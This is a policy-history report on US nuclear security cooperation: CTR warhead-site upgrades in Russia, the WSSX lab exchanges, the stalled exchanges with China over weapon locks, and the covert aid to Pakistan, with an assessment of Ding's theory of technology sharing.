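While the Pentagon waited for access to the storage sites, the Energy Department made much faster progress with the Russian navy. The navy had asked for help with its warheads in 1998, when the department was already helping to protect its reactor fuel. By January 2003 the department had improved the perimeters of 33 of the 36 warhead sites in its plan and had installed the full security system at eight. The Pentagon had not installed a full system at any storage site, despite spending $35 million to test the equipment at a centre near Moscow.

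American officials, guessing at Russian motives, gave GAO two possible explanations. The Energy Department sent civilian security experts, while the Pentagon sent people from the armed forces that Russia's military had spent decades preparing to fight. Russian law may also have treated the 12th Main Directorate's storage sites as more sensitive than the navy's operational sites. The earlier work on reactor fuel probably helped too, because naval officers already knew the Energy Department and had seen what it did with its access.

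The resulting access rules were odd as a way to prevent theft. Americans could visit piers where submarines docked with nuclear missiles aboard, but not most of the depots where warheads sat in long-term storage. They did not ask to enter the bunkers. They needed to see the perimeter, the entrance and the guards' buildings, where most of the new equipment would go. But a visitor who studies those places also learns how to get past them, and a visit reveals the location of a site that might be a target in a war.

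The Ministry of Defence finally signed an agreement with the Pentagon in February 2003 that allowed limited visits to sites for which the ministry requested help. At a summit in Bratislava in February 2005, Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin agreed to speed up the work, and Russia then offered access to 15 more warhead sites.

GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) reported much more progress than its first review four years earlier. By the end of fiscal 2006, the two departments had spent about $920 million on protecting Russian warheads. They had improved 62 of the 97 sites they planned to help. The Energy Department had worked on 50 of them for about $374 million. The Pentagon had worked on 12, but its $546 million also covered transport, training and the inventory system, so the departments' spending per site can't be fairly compared. Of the 62 sites, 45 were temporary, such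 as the places where crews transfer warheads between trains and trucks. Both departments later reported that they had finished installing the upgrades by the end of 2008.

### What the United States could not check

A count of improved sites shows where the equipment went, but not that the warheads were safe from theft. The Energy Department had a similar problem in its work on plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the nuclear material that could be used to make a new weapon. It reported having "secured" 175 buildings in Russia and other countries, but GAO found that 51 of them, all in the Russian weapons complex, did not yet have all the planned upgrades. The department counted a building as secure once it had stronger doors, better locks and other basic measures, even though most of the protection against theft by employees came later. The department agreed that this measure was confusing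 and said it was changing it, but its next budget request still used the old one.

The figures for warhead sites need similar caution, although GAO did not make the same finding about them. In early 2003, 25 of the 33 naval sites that the Energy Department had improved still lacked the full system. The department's teams had also not visited nine of the 33, partly because the Ministry of Defence restricted access and partly because the teams could make only a limited number of trips each year.

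Equipment also wears out. The Energy Department finished upgrades at one nuclear material facility in 1998 but could not return between 1999 and 2002. When its officials returned, they found the equipment in severe disrepair, and the department spent about $800,000 repairing it. In 2007 neither department had agreed with Russia on how Americans would make follow-up visits to 44 permanent warhead sites. That April the two governments agreed on a plan for Russia to maintain the American-funded systems at nuclear material sites, but according to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Material Security Agreement Reached*, the plan did not cover Russia's warhead storage sites.

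Relaxing the demand for access did not always solve the problem. The Energy Department estimated that two plants where Russia assembled and dismantled warheads held hundreds of tonnes of weapons-usable material. In 2004 the department showed senior Russian officials the equivalent American plant, Pantex in Texas, but Russia did not offer a visit in return. The department then offered help without access. Rosatom, the agency that runs Russia's nuclear industry, rejected that too and said it was not interested in working together at these plants, so its objection evidently went beyond inspections.

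Some American demands for information were closer to arms control than to security. The Pentagon helped build a large, heavily protected store at Mayak, in the Urals, for material from dismantled warheads, and wanted proof that the plutonium going in had come from warheads. Such proof would not protect the plutonium from theft, but it would show that Russia was reducing its stockpile. The two governments had still not agreed on how to provide it when Russia began loading the store in July 2006.

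No theft of a Russian warhead has been confirmed, so nobody can calculate how many thefts the upgrades prevented. The case for them depends on the condition of the sites beforehand and on a judgement about how tempted a poorly paid guard or officer would have been to sell a weapon. The equipment installed at the navy's sites very probably made theft harder. The evidence is weaker for the directorate's depots, where the Americans saw less and had no agreed way to check the equipment afterwards.

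### The conditions in the law

CTR set no ceiling on Russian warheads, but Congress attached conditions to its help. The *Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991*, passed that November, required the president to certify to Congress that a recipient was committed to several actions before it could receive American help to destroy weapons. In the text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, these include investing substantially in dismantling the weapons and forgoing any military modernization beyond legitimate defence needs.

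A 1992 act restated the conditions. In the version reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the recipient also had to forgo replacing the weapons it destroyed, keep components from destroyed nuclear weapons out of new ones, help the United States verify the destruction and comply with all relevant arms control agreements. Congress kept similar conditions in the 1993 law that governed CTR for most of the program's existence, and applied them to assistance more broadly, including help with guarding warheads.

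The conditions on this aid were not arms limits in the ordinary sense. Congress did not define "legitimate" defence needs, and the president only had to judge that Russia was committed to the conditions. If Russia had added a hundred warheads, a president who wanted to continue the aid could have decided that they met a legitimate need. The ban on replacing destroyed weapons came closer to a limit, since it was meant to stop Russia from using American money to destroy old missiles and then building the same number of new ones. But it was a condition that Congress attached to its own spending, and it did not restrict American forces in return.

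The requirement to comply with arms control agreements had a more direct effect. In January 2002 the Bush administration refused to certify that Russia was meeting it, partly because of American doubts about whether Russia had declared all its chemical weapons. As a result, the Pentagon could not sign new contracts for warhead security for eight months, though it could continue work under existing ones.

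The refusal probably did little damage to warhead security. It mainly delayed an $83 million contract to install full security systems at eight storage sites, which the Pentagon had planned to sign earlier in 2002 but did not sign until September. American teams could not have started work at those sites anyway, because Russia did not sign the access agreement until February 2003. If the sites had been open, the refusal would have delayed protection against insiders by most of a year.

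Congress then loosened the link between this aid and arms control. In December 2002 it allowed the president to waive the conditions on the aid for a year at a time, if he certified that a waiver was important to national security and explained which Russian activities prevented normal certification. Bush used this power on 14 January 2003. Congress repealed the conditions in August 2007, according to the notes in the United States Code's *Cooperative Threat Reduction with States of Former Soviet Union* (2010).

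By that time, the United States had already improved most of the warhead sites it planned to help. For most of the programme's life, then, American help in protecting Russia's warheads depended at least formally on Russia's arms control behaviour, though never on a particular number of weapons. The waiver made the help less dependent on that behaviour in practice, but the president had to tell Congress what Russia was doing wrong each time he used it.

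### The 2003 guidelines on operational sites

The same month that Bush waived the conditions, his administration introduced a different restriction. For three years, the Energy Department and the Pentagon had followed different policies towards the same arsenal. The Energy Department had acted on the navy's requests, many of which concerned operational sites, where crews attached warheads to missiles, loaded them onto submarines or docked submarines that already carried them. The Pentagon had kept to storage sites, partly to avoid difficult decisions about helping active military bases.

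The January 2003 guidelines settled the matter largely in the Pentagon's favour. They allowed help for storage sites and rail transfer points that supported storage, consolidation, dismantling or force reductions. With some exceptions, they barred help for operational sites where personnel might handle warheads during training or deployment. Officials feared that helping those sites would strengthen Russia's offensive nuclear force.

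U.S. security assistance could plausibly have strengthened Russia's military. A navy that does not have to pay for its own fences and guard towers can spend more on keeping submarines at sea, and commanders who trust a pier's security may be more willing to keep warheads there. The size of the effect is less clear. A fence does not extend a missile's range or make it more accurate, and Russia was going to deploy submarines with or without U.S. help. GAO took no position on whether the help increased Russia's military capability.

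The restriction had a more visible effect at operational sites. The Energy Department had already improved the perimeters of 24 of them, but it now dropped plans for full security systems at many of those sites. This left them better protected against armed outsiders than against insiders with access. A warhead stolen from a pier is as dangerous as one stolen from a depot, and the navy had been willing to let Americans help protect the warheads at its piers.

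The Energy Department disputed this account in its comments to GAO. It said that since January 2002, a year before the guidelines, it had been withholding full systems from about half the sites the navy had nominated. Its main reason was that warheads spent very little time at some of these sites, so a full system would not be worth the money. It also pointed out that operational sites handle warheads on their way out of service, and said it would continue to consider Russian proposals case by case.

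If the department was right, the guidelines did less harm than the number of sites suggests. Paying $10 million to protect a pier that is usually empty makes little sense when a depot full of warheads still has a weak fence. But the risk depends on more than how long a warhead stays, because people move and handle it while it is there. A rule based on how many warheads passed through, how long they stayed and how well the site protected them would have addressed the danger of theft more directly than one based on whether the site supported deployed forces.

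Under the guidelines, the United States generally would not help guard Russian warheads at the places where crews prepared them for use. This restriction, which an arms treaty would not have included, made the help depend on what Russia was doing with a warhead. Russia could still deploy as many warheads as its other agreements allowed.

### Did the money pay for new weapons?

Opponents of the Nunn-Lugar amendment had raised a related worry in 1991. Some called it foreign aid and wanted to spend the money on American forces. Others argued that if the United States paid to guard and dismantle old Soviet weapons, Moscow could use the savings to build new ones. The condition against excessive modernization addressed this concern. Members of Congress repeated both objections often over the following years.

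Senator Joe Biden replied to critics of the aid that the United States would be "assisting ourselves". This answers the complaint that the aid was charity, but not the concern that it could free money for Russian missiles. Aid frees money only if the recipient would otherwise have paid for the same thing. If Russia would have left a depot's fence broken, replacing it with American money adds security and saves Russia nothing.

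The Russian ministry could not find the money to install fencing it had received for free, so it probably would not have bought the fencing itself. In the 1990s, at least, most American spending on site security probably paid for work that Russia would not otherwise have done.

The critics had a stronger case on rail charges. The Pentagon paid the charges for warhead trains to a Russian ministry out of the American defence budget. Russia could in principle have moved the trains without this money by waiving the charges, which one part of its government imposed on another. The Pentagon justified the payments because the Ministry of Defence said it lacked the funds and because the trains were taking warheads to be dismantled or consolidated. The payments may have been a good bargain for the United States, but they relieved the Russian budget more obviously than a fence did.

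The objection also applies more strongly to dismantling missiles than to guarding warheads. START obliged Russia to eliminate launchers, so without American aid it would have had to pay for some of this work itself or break the treaty. In one dismantling project, the United States spent nearly $100 million on a plant to dispose of missile fuel, and in 2002 Russia said there was no fuel left to process because much of it had gone into space rockets. Representative Duncan Hunter cited this as evidence of CTR's potential for waste. Others replied that it was an exception in a programme that had spent more than $4 billion. The case shows how little control the Americans had over Russian choices, but not that Russia used the savings to build weapons.

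The form of the help limited how much Russia could divert. For example, in its work at nuclear facilities, the Energy Department could give guards helmets, radios and winter uniforms, but it could not supply weapons or ammunition or pay their salaries. CTR's authorized budget was also only about $300 million to $525 million a year between 1992 and 2012, and it covered nuclear, chemical and biological work in several countries, so any savings on Russian warhead security were a fraction of that.

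The argument about diverted money became stronger as Russia grew richer. In September 2006 Rosatom's deputy head said that Russia no longer needed American help and found it easier to pay for nuclear security itself. If so, American aid was more likely to replace Russian spending than add to it. Yet officials at three of the four civilian institutes that GAO visited worried about how they would maintain their equipment once the help ended. A rich state can still underfund the people who guard its nuclear material, so national wealth alone does not show whether aid still adds to what the state would spend itself.

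### The end of cooperation

The 1992 legal agreement had to be renewed periodically, and in mid-2012 the United States proposed another extension on mostly the same terms. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015), Russia had accepted those terms when it could not afford to secure its weapons alone, but no longer found them attractive because it could now pay for many of the projects. Its officials also did not want American contractors at sensitive military sites, even if refusing them meant losing the money. In October 2012 Russian officials indicated that they would let the agreement lapse, and it expired on 17 June 2013.

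Three days earlier, the two governments had signed a protocol that let some civilian nuclear security work continue under a separate agreement with European states. Russia's Ministry of Defence did not take part, so American help with guarding warheads and dismantling missiles ended. The Energy Department expected to keep working with Rosatom on nuclear material, but in late 2014 Russia told the United States it would no longer accept that help either.

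Relations had worsened badly by then because of Russia's aggression against Ukraine. In 2014 the House of Representatives tried to bar spending on threat reduction in Russia until Russian forces left occupied Ukrainian territory and Russia complied with two arms control treaties, on intermediate-range missiles and conventional forces in Europe. Congress had repealed the old link between security help and arms control seven years earlier, and many of its members now wanted to restore it. The final law dropped the House's requirements.

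New START capped both countries' long-range forces until February 2026, more than twelve years after American work on Russian warhead security had stopped. The arms limits lasted longer even though safety assistance does not require the recipient to give up any weapons. New START gave each side rights and obligations, whereas CTR sent American money and inspectors to Russia but no Russian money or inspectors to the United States. Once Russia no longer needed the money, it had much less reason to accept the inspectors.

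Russia may well have kept the warhead sites in good order since then. It had the funds, strong reasons of its own not to lose a warhead, and training and maintenance centres that the United States had helped build, including one near Murmansk for the navy's sites. But sensors and alarms need regular repair, and American officials lost even the limited opportunities they had to check them. GAO concluded in a 2020 review that past American involvement had improved the security of Russian nuclear material but that little was known about current conditions. Even less is public about the warhead depots, which Russia kept more closed than most nuclear material sites even while American funding continued.

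## How could weapons laboratories share safety technology without revealing weapon designs?

Engineers from American and Russian weapons laboratories were already discussing how to protect warheads while the Pentagon argued with Russia's Ministry of Defence over visits to warhead depots. They kept their designs secret by agreeing in advance what they would not discuss, working on problems common to any warhead, and having each side build its own equipment. American and Chinese weapons scientists had been in contact for longer but made less progress.

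A speech could convey the idea behind the simple locks of 1962, but engineers who want to build modern locks or flight sensors into a warhead need tacit knowledge, which documents don't capture and people pass on by working together. For example, they need to know which components behave oddly when hot, or what a false alarm looks like on the screen. Learning this takes visits, shared tests and many questions.

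Any discussion of safety technology can reveal sensitive information. An engineer who explains why a lock sits at a certain point in the circuit also reveals where a thief should try to bypass it. The recipient takes a risk too, because a designer who asks how to protect a particular cable from lightning tells a rival that the cable is vulnerable.

### Ding's theory

Jeffrey Ding argues in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* that a state's ability to help a rival with nuclear safety depends on how complex the technology is and how much the two countries' specialists have already cooperated. States can share a simple technology as a general idea, even if their specialists have never worked together. Sharing a complex one requires a long exchange of tacit knowledge. Even when leaders are on good terms, governments will risk that exchange only if their specialists have learned from earlier work to trust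 each other and to recognize what the other side won't discuss.

Ding compared four cases, drawing on 20 interviews as well as written records. They fit into a two-by-two table.

| | Little existing cooperation | Established cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple technology** | Sharing can succeed: Soviet Union, early 1960s | Sharing should be easy: none of the four cases |
| **Complex technology** | Sharing fails: China, 1990s; Pakistan, early 2000s | Sharing can succeed: Russia, 1990s and 2000s |

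The theory would be seriously weakened if a state had taught a rival to build a complex lock when their specialists had never worked together. None of the four cases shows this.

### Negative guidance

In the 1970s, the United States helped France with its nuclear weapons without handing over drawings. French specialists described what they planned to do, and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track. The practice became known as negative guidance because the Americans could warn that an approach would fail, which could save the French years of work without revealing the American solution.

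Negative guidance slows the loss of secrets but does not stop it. A truthful yes or no can halve the number of remaining possibilities, so twenty well-chosen questions could in principle pick out one design from about a million. The helper therefore has to limit which subjects it will discuss and sometimes refuse to answer, although a refusal may itself be a clue. The method is also as useful for making a weapon more powerful as for making it safer, and American advice to France also covered French missiles.

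This method requires the recipient to describe its own design first. France could accept this because the United States was an ally. A Russian designer who did the same would have revealed a Russian warhead's flaws to American weapons engineers. Rivals can use the method much more easily on equipment outside the weapon, where the recipient has less to reveal.

### The 1988 experiment and the symposia

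The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 was the first time American and Soviet weapons scientists worked together so close to their secrets. The two countries had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to measure the size of an explosion. In the experiment, each country let the other's specialists measure a nuclear test at its own site, in Nevada and at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan. In one technique, the hydrodynamic method, specialists calculated the size of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushed and shortened a cable buried near the bomb.

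The cable could also pick up the electromagnetic pulse from the bomb, which might reveal something about the design. Evgeny Avrorin, from the Russian weapons institute in Snezhinsk, recalled the problem in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023). His side at first found it hard to state its concern without disclosing sensitive information. The specialists then realized that they could filter out the high-frequency part of the pulse and still measure the size of the explosion.

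Avrorin considered trust the most important result of the experiment. The experiment supported a treaty that limited testing, and without that treaty the two countries' bomb designers would probably not have met at each other's test sites in 1988. The later work on warhead safety did not require Russia to accept any limits, but it depended on relationships and habits that earlier arms control had helped to create.

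The Russians began the next stage in December 1992, when specialists visiting Los Alamos to discuss a store for material from dismantled weapons asked for a separate conversation about taking warheads apart. They said the work was going to plan, but some problems might slow it and a little cooperation might help. Rady Ilkaev, a leading scientist at the weapons institute in Sarov, warned that both sides would have to manage anything so sensitive with care.

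Washington was slow to respond, so the laboratories started with something less sensitive. In April 1993 David Nokes of Sandia sent the Energy Department a proposal for a series of workshops on safety and security, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Surety Technology Symposia 1993-1994*. Three American laboratories and three Russian counterparts would discuss concepts and methods but nothing specific to a weapon. The topics included risk analysis, transport, human reliability and the way engineered systems respond to abnormal conditions. Sandia put $1 million from its weapons programme into contacts with the Russians. Its vice president, Roger Hagengruber, later recalled that at least 80 per cent of the government money for this work went to Russia.

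More than 170 experts attended the first symposium, a five-day meeting in Snezhinsk in October 1993. The second, in Albuquerque a few weeks later, covered transport and containers that can survive an accident. Meetings on hazardous materials and the safety of high explosives followed in 1994.

General topics like these were useful because engineers could compare ways of estimating how hot a burning truck gets, and for how long, without saying at what temperature their own warhead's parts fail. Each laboratory could then put its own secret figures into the shared method at home. According to Rodion Voznyuk, an analyst at Snezhinsk, the meetings also let Russian security officials see that scientists could talk without breaking the rules.

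The two governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement, known as WSSX, on 16 December 1994, and it took effect the following June. The laboratories organized the work in three groups, one on dismantling warheads, one on protecting nuclear components by external means, and one on sensitive information and emergencies. The external protection group moved fastest, and its Russian co-chairman, German Smirnov, thought this was because its subject was the least sensitive.

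The Russians had first raised the subject of dismantling warheads in 1992, but the laboratories held only one workshop on it, in Sarov in June 2000. Specialists from Livermore, the third American weapons laboratory, described using the solvent dimethyl sulfoxide to dissolve high explosive stuck to other warhead parts. The Russians announced that the Americans had given them a gift. The technique made a dangerous job safer, and Livermore could explain it without describing the warhead around the explosive.

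### TOBOS and the monitoring of warheads

The most ambitious project under WSSX was TOBOS, whose Russian initials stand for technologies for the safety of hazardous systems. It grew out of an earlier device called AMIS, which monitors the condition of a warhead inside its container. Russian weapons institutes and commercial companies designed AMIS, while Sandia was developing a similar system, the T-1. The two sides then exchanged equipment, and Sandia and its Russian counterpart, the Moscow institute VNIIA, each tested the other country's system. Andrey Sviridov of VNIIA said in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies roundtable that both systems worked and did much the same job.

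The 12th Main Directorate then offered a Ministry of Defence research centre in northern St Petersburg, where specialists tested versions of AMIS for storage sites, trucks and trains. In Ding's account, the Russians built their own system, and the Americans helped with test sites and finding faults. The two sides did not share codes or performance data.

An American engineer could therefore point out that a sensor had missed an opened container without learning how the finished system would protect its signals. Withholding the codes prevented outsiders from using them to fake a signal that all was well. Withholding performance data concealed what the system was likely to miss, which would interest a military planner as much as a thief. Because the Russians did the final engineering, they had less reason to fear that Sandia had hidden something in the equipment.

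Sandia worked in a similar way with the Sarov institute, VNIIEF. *SNL/VNIIEF Storage Monitoring Collaboration* describes joint development and testing of the American T-1 and a Russian radio tag, followed by field trials of remote monitoring. The partners wanted to reduce human access to nuclear material, detect safety problems quickly, and provide information for international accounting with fewer intrusive visits. Equipment for guarding weapons could also be useful for arms control, because a sensor that warns a guard of tampering can also help show an inspector that a container has stayed closed.

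TOBOS involved the Russian military more closely than most WSSX work. Sviridov thought AMIS and TOBOS may have been the only projects in which the 12th Main Directorate took an active part. He said specialists later worked on introducing some of the technology at Ministry of Defence facilities, but he did not say how many warheads it protected.

The TOBOS container sensor was also easier to share than a lock would have been, because it stays outside the warhead. The project shows that rivals can work together on complex equipment around a weapon, but it is weaker evidence that they could do the same with a modern permissive action link.

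### Why the Chinese exchanges stopped short

China asked for help with locks for nuclear weapons about a decade before the Russians asked for help with dismantling. In the early 1980s Harold Agnew, a physicist and former director of Los Alamos, visited the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. His hosts asked for help with these locks, known as permissive action links, and he took the request to Washington. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, describes the episode in his memoir, *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). He writes that Energy Department officials refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.

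The legal argument against sharing lock technology with China looks weak. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids giving nuclear weapons to anyone and helping non-nuclear-weapon states make them, but a lock is not a weapon, and the treaty classes China as a nuclear-weapon state. American secrecy law was a stronger obstacle. Officials also feared that if China learned how American locks worked, it might learn how to defeat them. Ding considers this practical objection central.

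The Chinese had reasons for suspicion as well. In June 1990 five Americans visited Lop Nur and other weapons sites. According to Hecker, the Chinese knew that only two of them, John Hopkins and his wife Adele, were full-fledged Los Alamos weapons scientists. The other three had analysed foreign weapons for American intelligence. China gave them remarkable access anyway. In 1994 a Chinese delegation asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return. The Energy Department refused, although Soviet scientists had measured an American explosion there six years earlier.

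China may have needed help with warhead safety more than Russia did. In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues told the Energy Department that China had built its arsenal mainly for reliability and relied on careful handling to prevent accidents. Chinese warheads apparently lacked "one-point safety", a design standard that prevents a significant nuclear yield if the explosive is accidentally detonated at any single point. They also did not appear to use insensitive high explosive. Hecker visited the main Chinese weapons centre at Mianyang that October, and his hosts were particularly interested in working on the safety and security of the weapons themselves. He recommended including weapons safety in the programme.

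The State Department instead limited the initial work to non-proliferation and safeguarding nuclear material. Officials from six government bodies oversaw the laboratories' contacts, and many in Washington worried about Chinese espionage and possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. American specialists still shared basic methods for physically protecting and accounting for nuclear material. In June 1998 they spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials how to combine these methods in a single system. Their hosts came from a civilian institute, and by then, Hecker writes, Los Alamos had lost its close ties with the Chinese weapons designers.

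An American who advised China on one part of its warhead redesign could have ended up helping with the rest, a problem that help with fences does not raise. Scientists at Mianyang told Hecker's group that China needed a few more nuclear tests to make its warheads safer. That same week, without Hecker's knowledge, China carried out a test. Hecker cites a later history by Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher, which says the test demonstrated principles for more advanced warheads that would eventually allow China to put several on one missile. A test in July 1996 demonstrated the use of insensitive high explosive. The Chinese may well have been sincere about safety, but they were redesigning their warheads for several purposes at once.

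The exchanges ended with the Cox report. In 1998 a House of Representatives committee under Christopher Cox began investigating how China had obtained American missile and space technology, and it later added the nuclear laboratories to its inquiry. That part of the inquiry grew out of documents that a Chinese informant had brought to the CIA in Taiwan in 1995. The committee's classified report of January 1999 concluded that China had stolen design information on advanced American warheads. In March newspapers reported that a spy at Los Alamos was suspected, and the dispute became a national scandal.

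An intelligence panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified warhead information through espionage, and thought the information had probably helped Chinese designers choose which approaches to pursue. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information in its own designs than copied American ones. It also recommended a separate assessment of the laboratory contacts, including their possible value for safety and command and control. Hecker writes that Washington ignored this advice. The Chinese government broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories.

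Later attempts to revive the exchange failed over the wording of a letter. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw Chinese weapons research, wanted the Energy Department to state that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. Linton Brooks, who headed the American nuclear weapons agency, could get his colleagues to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". However, civilian institutes resumed work on nuclear security, and Hecker believes that Chinese weapons sites benefited indirectly. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford University programme that worked with Chinese experts on nuclear and radiological terrorism between 2014 and 2020.

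According to NTI (2026), an American non-profit group, strategic competition has derailed official engagement between the United States and China on nuclear security. Experts still met unofficially outside Beijing in July 2026.

Russia was also a possible source of help for China. Chinese and Russian weapons institutes began working together in 1992, and Hecker's 1994 paper suggested that Russia might already have helped China with locks. He offers no proof, and the records he found point mostly to weapons-related research, with much less on safety. If Russia did help with locks, the American refusal denied Washington a view of the Chinese programme without keeping the technology from China.

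### Was trust between scientists the reason?

Ding's theory fits this history, but four cases that he chose himself are weak evidence for it. Of the three that involve complex technology, only Russia's succeeded. Russia in the 1990s differed from China and Pakistan in so many ways that the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

Money may have been one reason Russian laboratories cooperated. Yuri Barmakov, who directed VNIIA, said that his institute's first two motives were curiosity and "materialistic interest", because even modest American contracts were a great help. By the early 2000s, the institute's finances had recovered and its interests had become more scientific, but the cooperation was slowing down. Voznyuk accepted that Russia was in economic trouble but did not think this was the main reason for cooperating. American officials had an unusual reason to offer help, since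 the Soviet state had just collapsed with thousands of warheads in its depots. China was in no such crisis in 1994, and Hecker did not find the turmoil he had expected there.

Politics in Washington is another possible explanation, and here Hecker provides the best evidence against a simple version of the theory. The same laboratories proposed similar exchanges with China and Russia at about the same time, and their government treated the two proposals very differently. By 1994 Los Alamos had dealt with people from the Chinese weapons programme for more than a decade. The scientists wanted to go further, but the State Department chose a narrower programme. Officials were difficult about Russia too, and Nokes complained that the American bureaucracy was "geared to preventing collaboration". But none of them was willing to forbid Sandia's first workshops, and in 1996 President Clinton signed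 a directive supporting the work.

Hecker helped organize both programmes and regrets that the Chinese one ended, so he may overstate how ready the laboratories were. A decade of visits and lectures is also less demanding than measuring each other's nuclear explosions. Ding can reasonably reply that the Chinese contacts never became the kind of cooperation his theory requires.

He answers the political explanation more broadly by comparing the cases. The United States told the Soviet Union about locks weeks after the Cuban missile crisis, yet later refused them to Pakistan when it needed Pakistani help. If political friendship were decisive, one would expect the reverse. The officials' stated fear that locks would reveal their own weaknesses also fits the theory, because that fear grows as the technology becomes more complex.

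This answer rules out the idea that states simply help their friends and refuse their enemies. It is much weaker evidence that politics was unimportant for complex technology. The Soviet case involved general descriptions that were easy to share, so it cannot show that a hostile government would have permitted years of joint engineering. Ding also cannot easily treat cooperation as separate from politics, because political decisions helped determine which scientists got the chance to trust each other. Governments arranged the 1988 experiment because they wanted to verify a treaty, and the Energy Department kept Chinese scientists out of Nevada.

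The later history of WSSX also suggests that trust alone could not sustain cooperation. By fiscal year 2003 American and Russian specialists had worked together for about a decade, but their funding was falling and the list of permitted topics was shrinking. Jerry Freedman, who managed much of the work from Washington, recalled disputes over liability and Russian demands for a more formal agreement between governments. Eventually his part of the programme consisted of little more than annual meetings to present papers.

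The evidence supports a more limited version of Ding's claim. American and Russian specialists could probably share more because they had learned from working together how to describe problems and test equipment without revealing secrets, but this experience did not determine whether their governments would let them try.

That limit matters for proposals to begin with safe subjects. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes from the history of locks that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. It nevertheless suggests that avoiding technical matters with China may be safer, and recommends topics such as incident reporting. The 1993 symposia offer some support for this approach, since they too avoided anything specific to a weapon. But the Russian and American participants were weapons engineers who already hoped to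 move on to harder problems. Talks among officials about reporting procedures would give engineers much less practice in working near a secret without revealing it.

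## What nuclear security help did Pakistan get, and why did it not include American locks?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States began a secret programme to help Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons. It spent almost $100 million on equipment and training over six years. American officials again argued about whether to share the locks known as permissive action links (PALs), and decided not to. The money came from secret parts of the federal budget, so the public has nothing like GAO's audits of the work in Russia. Most of what outsiders know comes from a New York Times article, Sanger and Broad's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007), and from interviews with officials around that time or later.

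The newspaper had known about the programme for more than three years. It held the story because the Bush administration argued that publicity could hurt the effort. Columbia Journalism Review pointed out in *The Times's Three-Year Silence on Pakistan's Nukes* (2007) that NBC and the New Yorker had reported the main points before the article appeared.

Both governments have confirmed part of the story. Richard Armitage, a former deputy secretary of state, said in November 2007 that the United States had spent "considerable time" working with the Pakistani military on the security of its weapons, according to Kerr and Nikitin's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (2010), a report for Congress. In a statement reproduced in Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007), Pakistan's Foreign Office called the Times article distorted and exaggerated, but acknowledged "rudimentary training", ideas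 on security and surveillance, and basic equipment for tracing nuclear material. The $100 million figure and most of the equipment list come from unnamed American officials. Pakistan denies that the United States supplied locks or gained access to its weapons sites.

Pakistan's denials may not be reliable. In November 2009 a Foreign Office spokesperson said that Pakistan had never held talks with American officials about the security of its arsenal, although the same office had described the cooperation two years earlier. The spokesperson was responding to a press report about American plans to secure the weapons in a crisis, which may explain why the denial was so sweeping.

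### An uneasy partner

Pakistan stood somewhere between a close American ally like Britain and a declared enemy like the Soviet Union. The United States cut off military and financial aid in 1990, when President George H. W. Bush could no longer certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device. It added sanctions after Pakistan's first nuclear tests in 1998, then lifted them after September 2001, when it needed Pakistan's help for the war in Afghanistan. By late 2007 the United States had given Pakistan about $10 billion in known aid, with slightly less than one per cent going to the nuclear security programme. It had named Pakistan a "major non-NATO ally" in 2004. Truthdig's *The Nuclear Danger in Asia* reports that two decades later a senior White House official, Jon Finer, warned that Pakistan was pursuing "increasingly sophisticated missile technology".

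Pakistan's case differs from the Soviet and Russian ones. American officials feared that the Taliban, al-Qaeda or a sympathizer inside the programme would get hold of a weapon. Pakistan had built its weapons to deter India, and the officials did not expect it to mistake an accident for an American attack.

Pakistan was also much weaker relative to the United States than Russia was. Russia could retaliate massively against anyone who attacked its depots, but Pakistan had a small arsenal and feared that the United States might seize or destroy it. As American forces prepared to attack the Taliban in 2001, President Pervez Musharraf reportedly moved the weapons to at least six secret new locations. He said he sided with Washington partly to protect Pakistan's nuclear and missile assets. Pakistan was friendlier to the United States than Russia had been during the Cold War, but it had at least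 as much reason to hide its weapons from American visitors.

### What the money bought

The Energy and State departments designed the programme and drew heavily on the American work in Russia. Much of the money paid for physical security, such as fencing, surveillance systems and equipment for tracking nuclear material that left a secure area. Pakistan also received helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detectors. *Nuclear Security Cooperation Between the United States and Pakistan*, Grotto and Hammer's survey of public reports from 2000 to 2009, also lists intrusion detectors and electronic identification systems.

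The United States trained Pakistani personnel in America and helped pay for a training centre in Pakistan. The centre was supposed to open in 2007, but that November American officials said it was nowhere near finished. American experts also offered a model for a personnel reliability programme. Such programmes use repeated psychological tests and other checks to help managers judge whether people with access to weapons or secrets remain stable and loyal.

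Pakistan had a particular need for such checks. Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who ran its main uranium enrichment laboratory, had sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. As head of the laboratory, he did not have to break in. Sanger and Broad report that his dealings convinced the Pakistanis that they needed better protection.

Cooperation may have begun before September 2001. Grotto and Hammer describe a committee of American and Pakistani scientists that met in 2000 to help Pakistan create secure command codes. By February 2004 a committee, probably the same one, was meeting every two or three months. Its members reportedly included General Khalid Kidwai, who ran Pakistan's arsenal, and officials from the CIA, the Pentagon and the American weapons laboratories.

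In Russia, the Pentagon had refused to pay for installing fences at depots its staff could not visit. It was harder to insist on such access in Pakistan. The Pakistani government was often reluctant to show American officials how or where it used the equipment, because that could reveal where the weapons were or how much bomb fuel the country was making. A former official involved in the programme told the Times, "You are never sure what you really accomplished."

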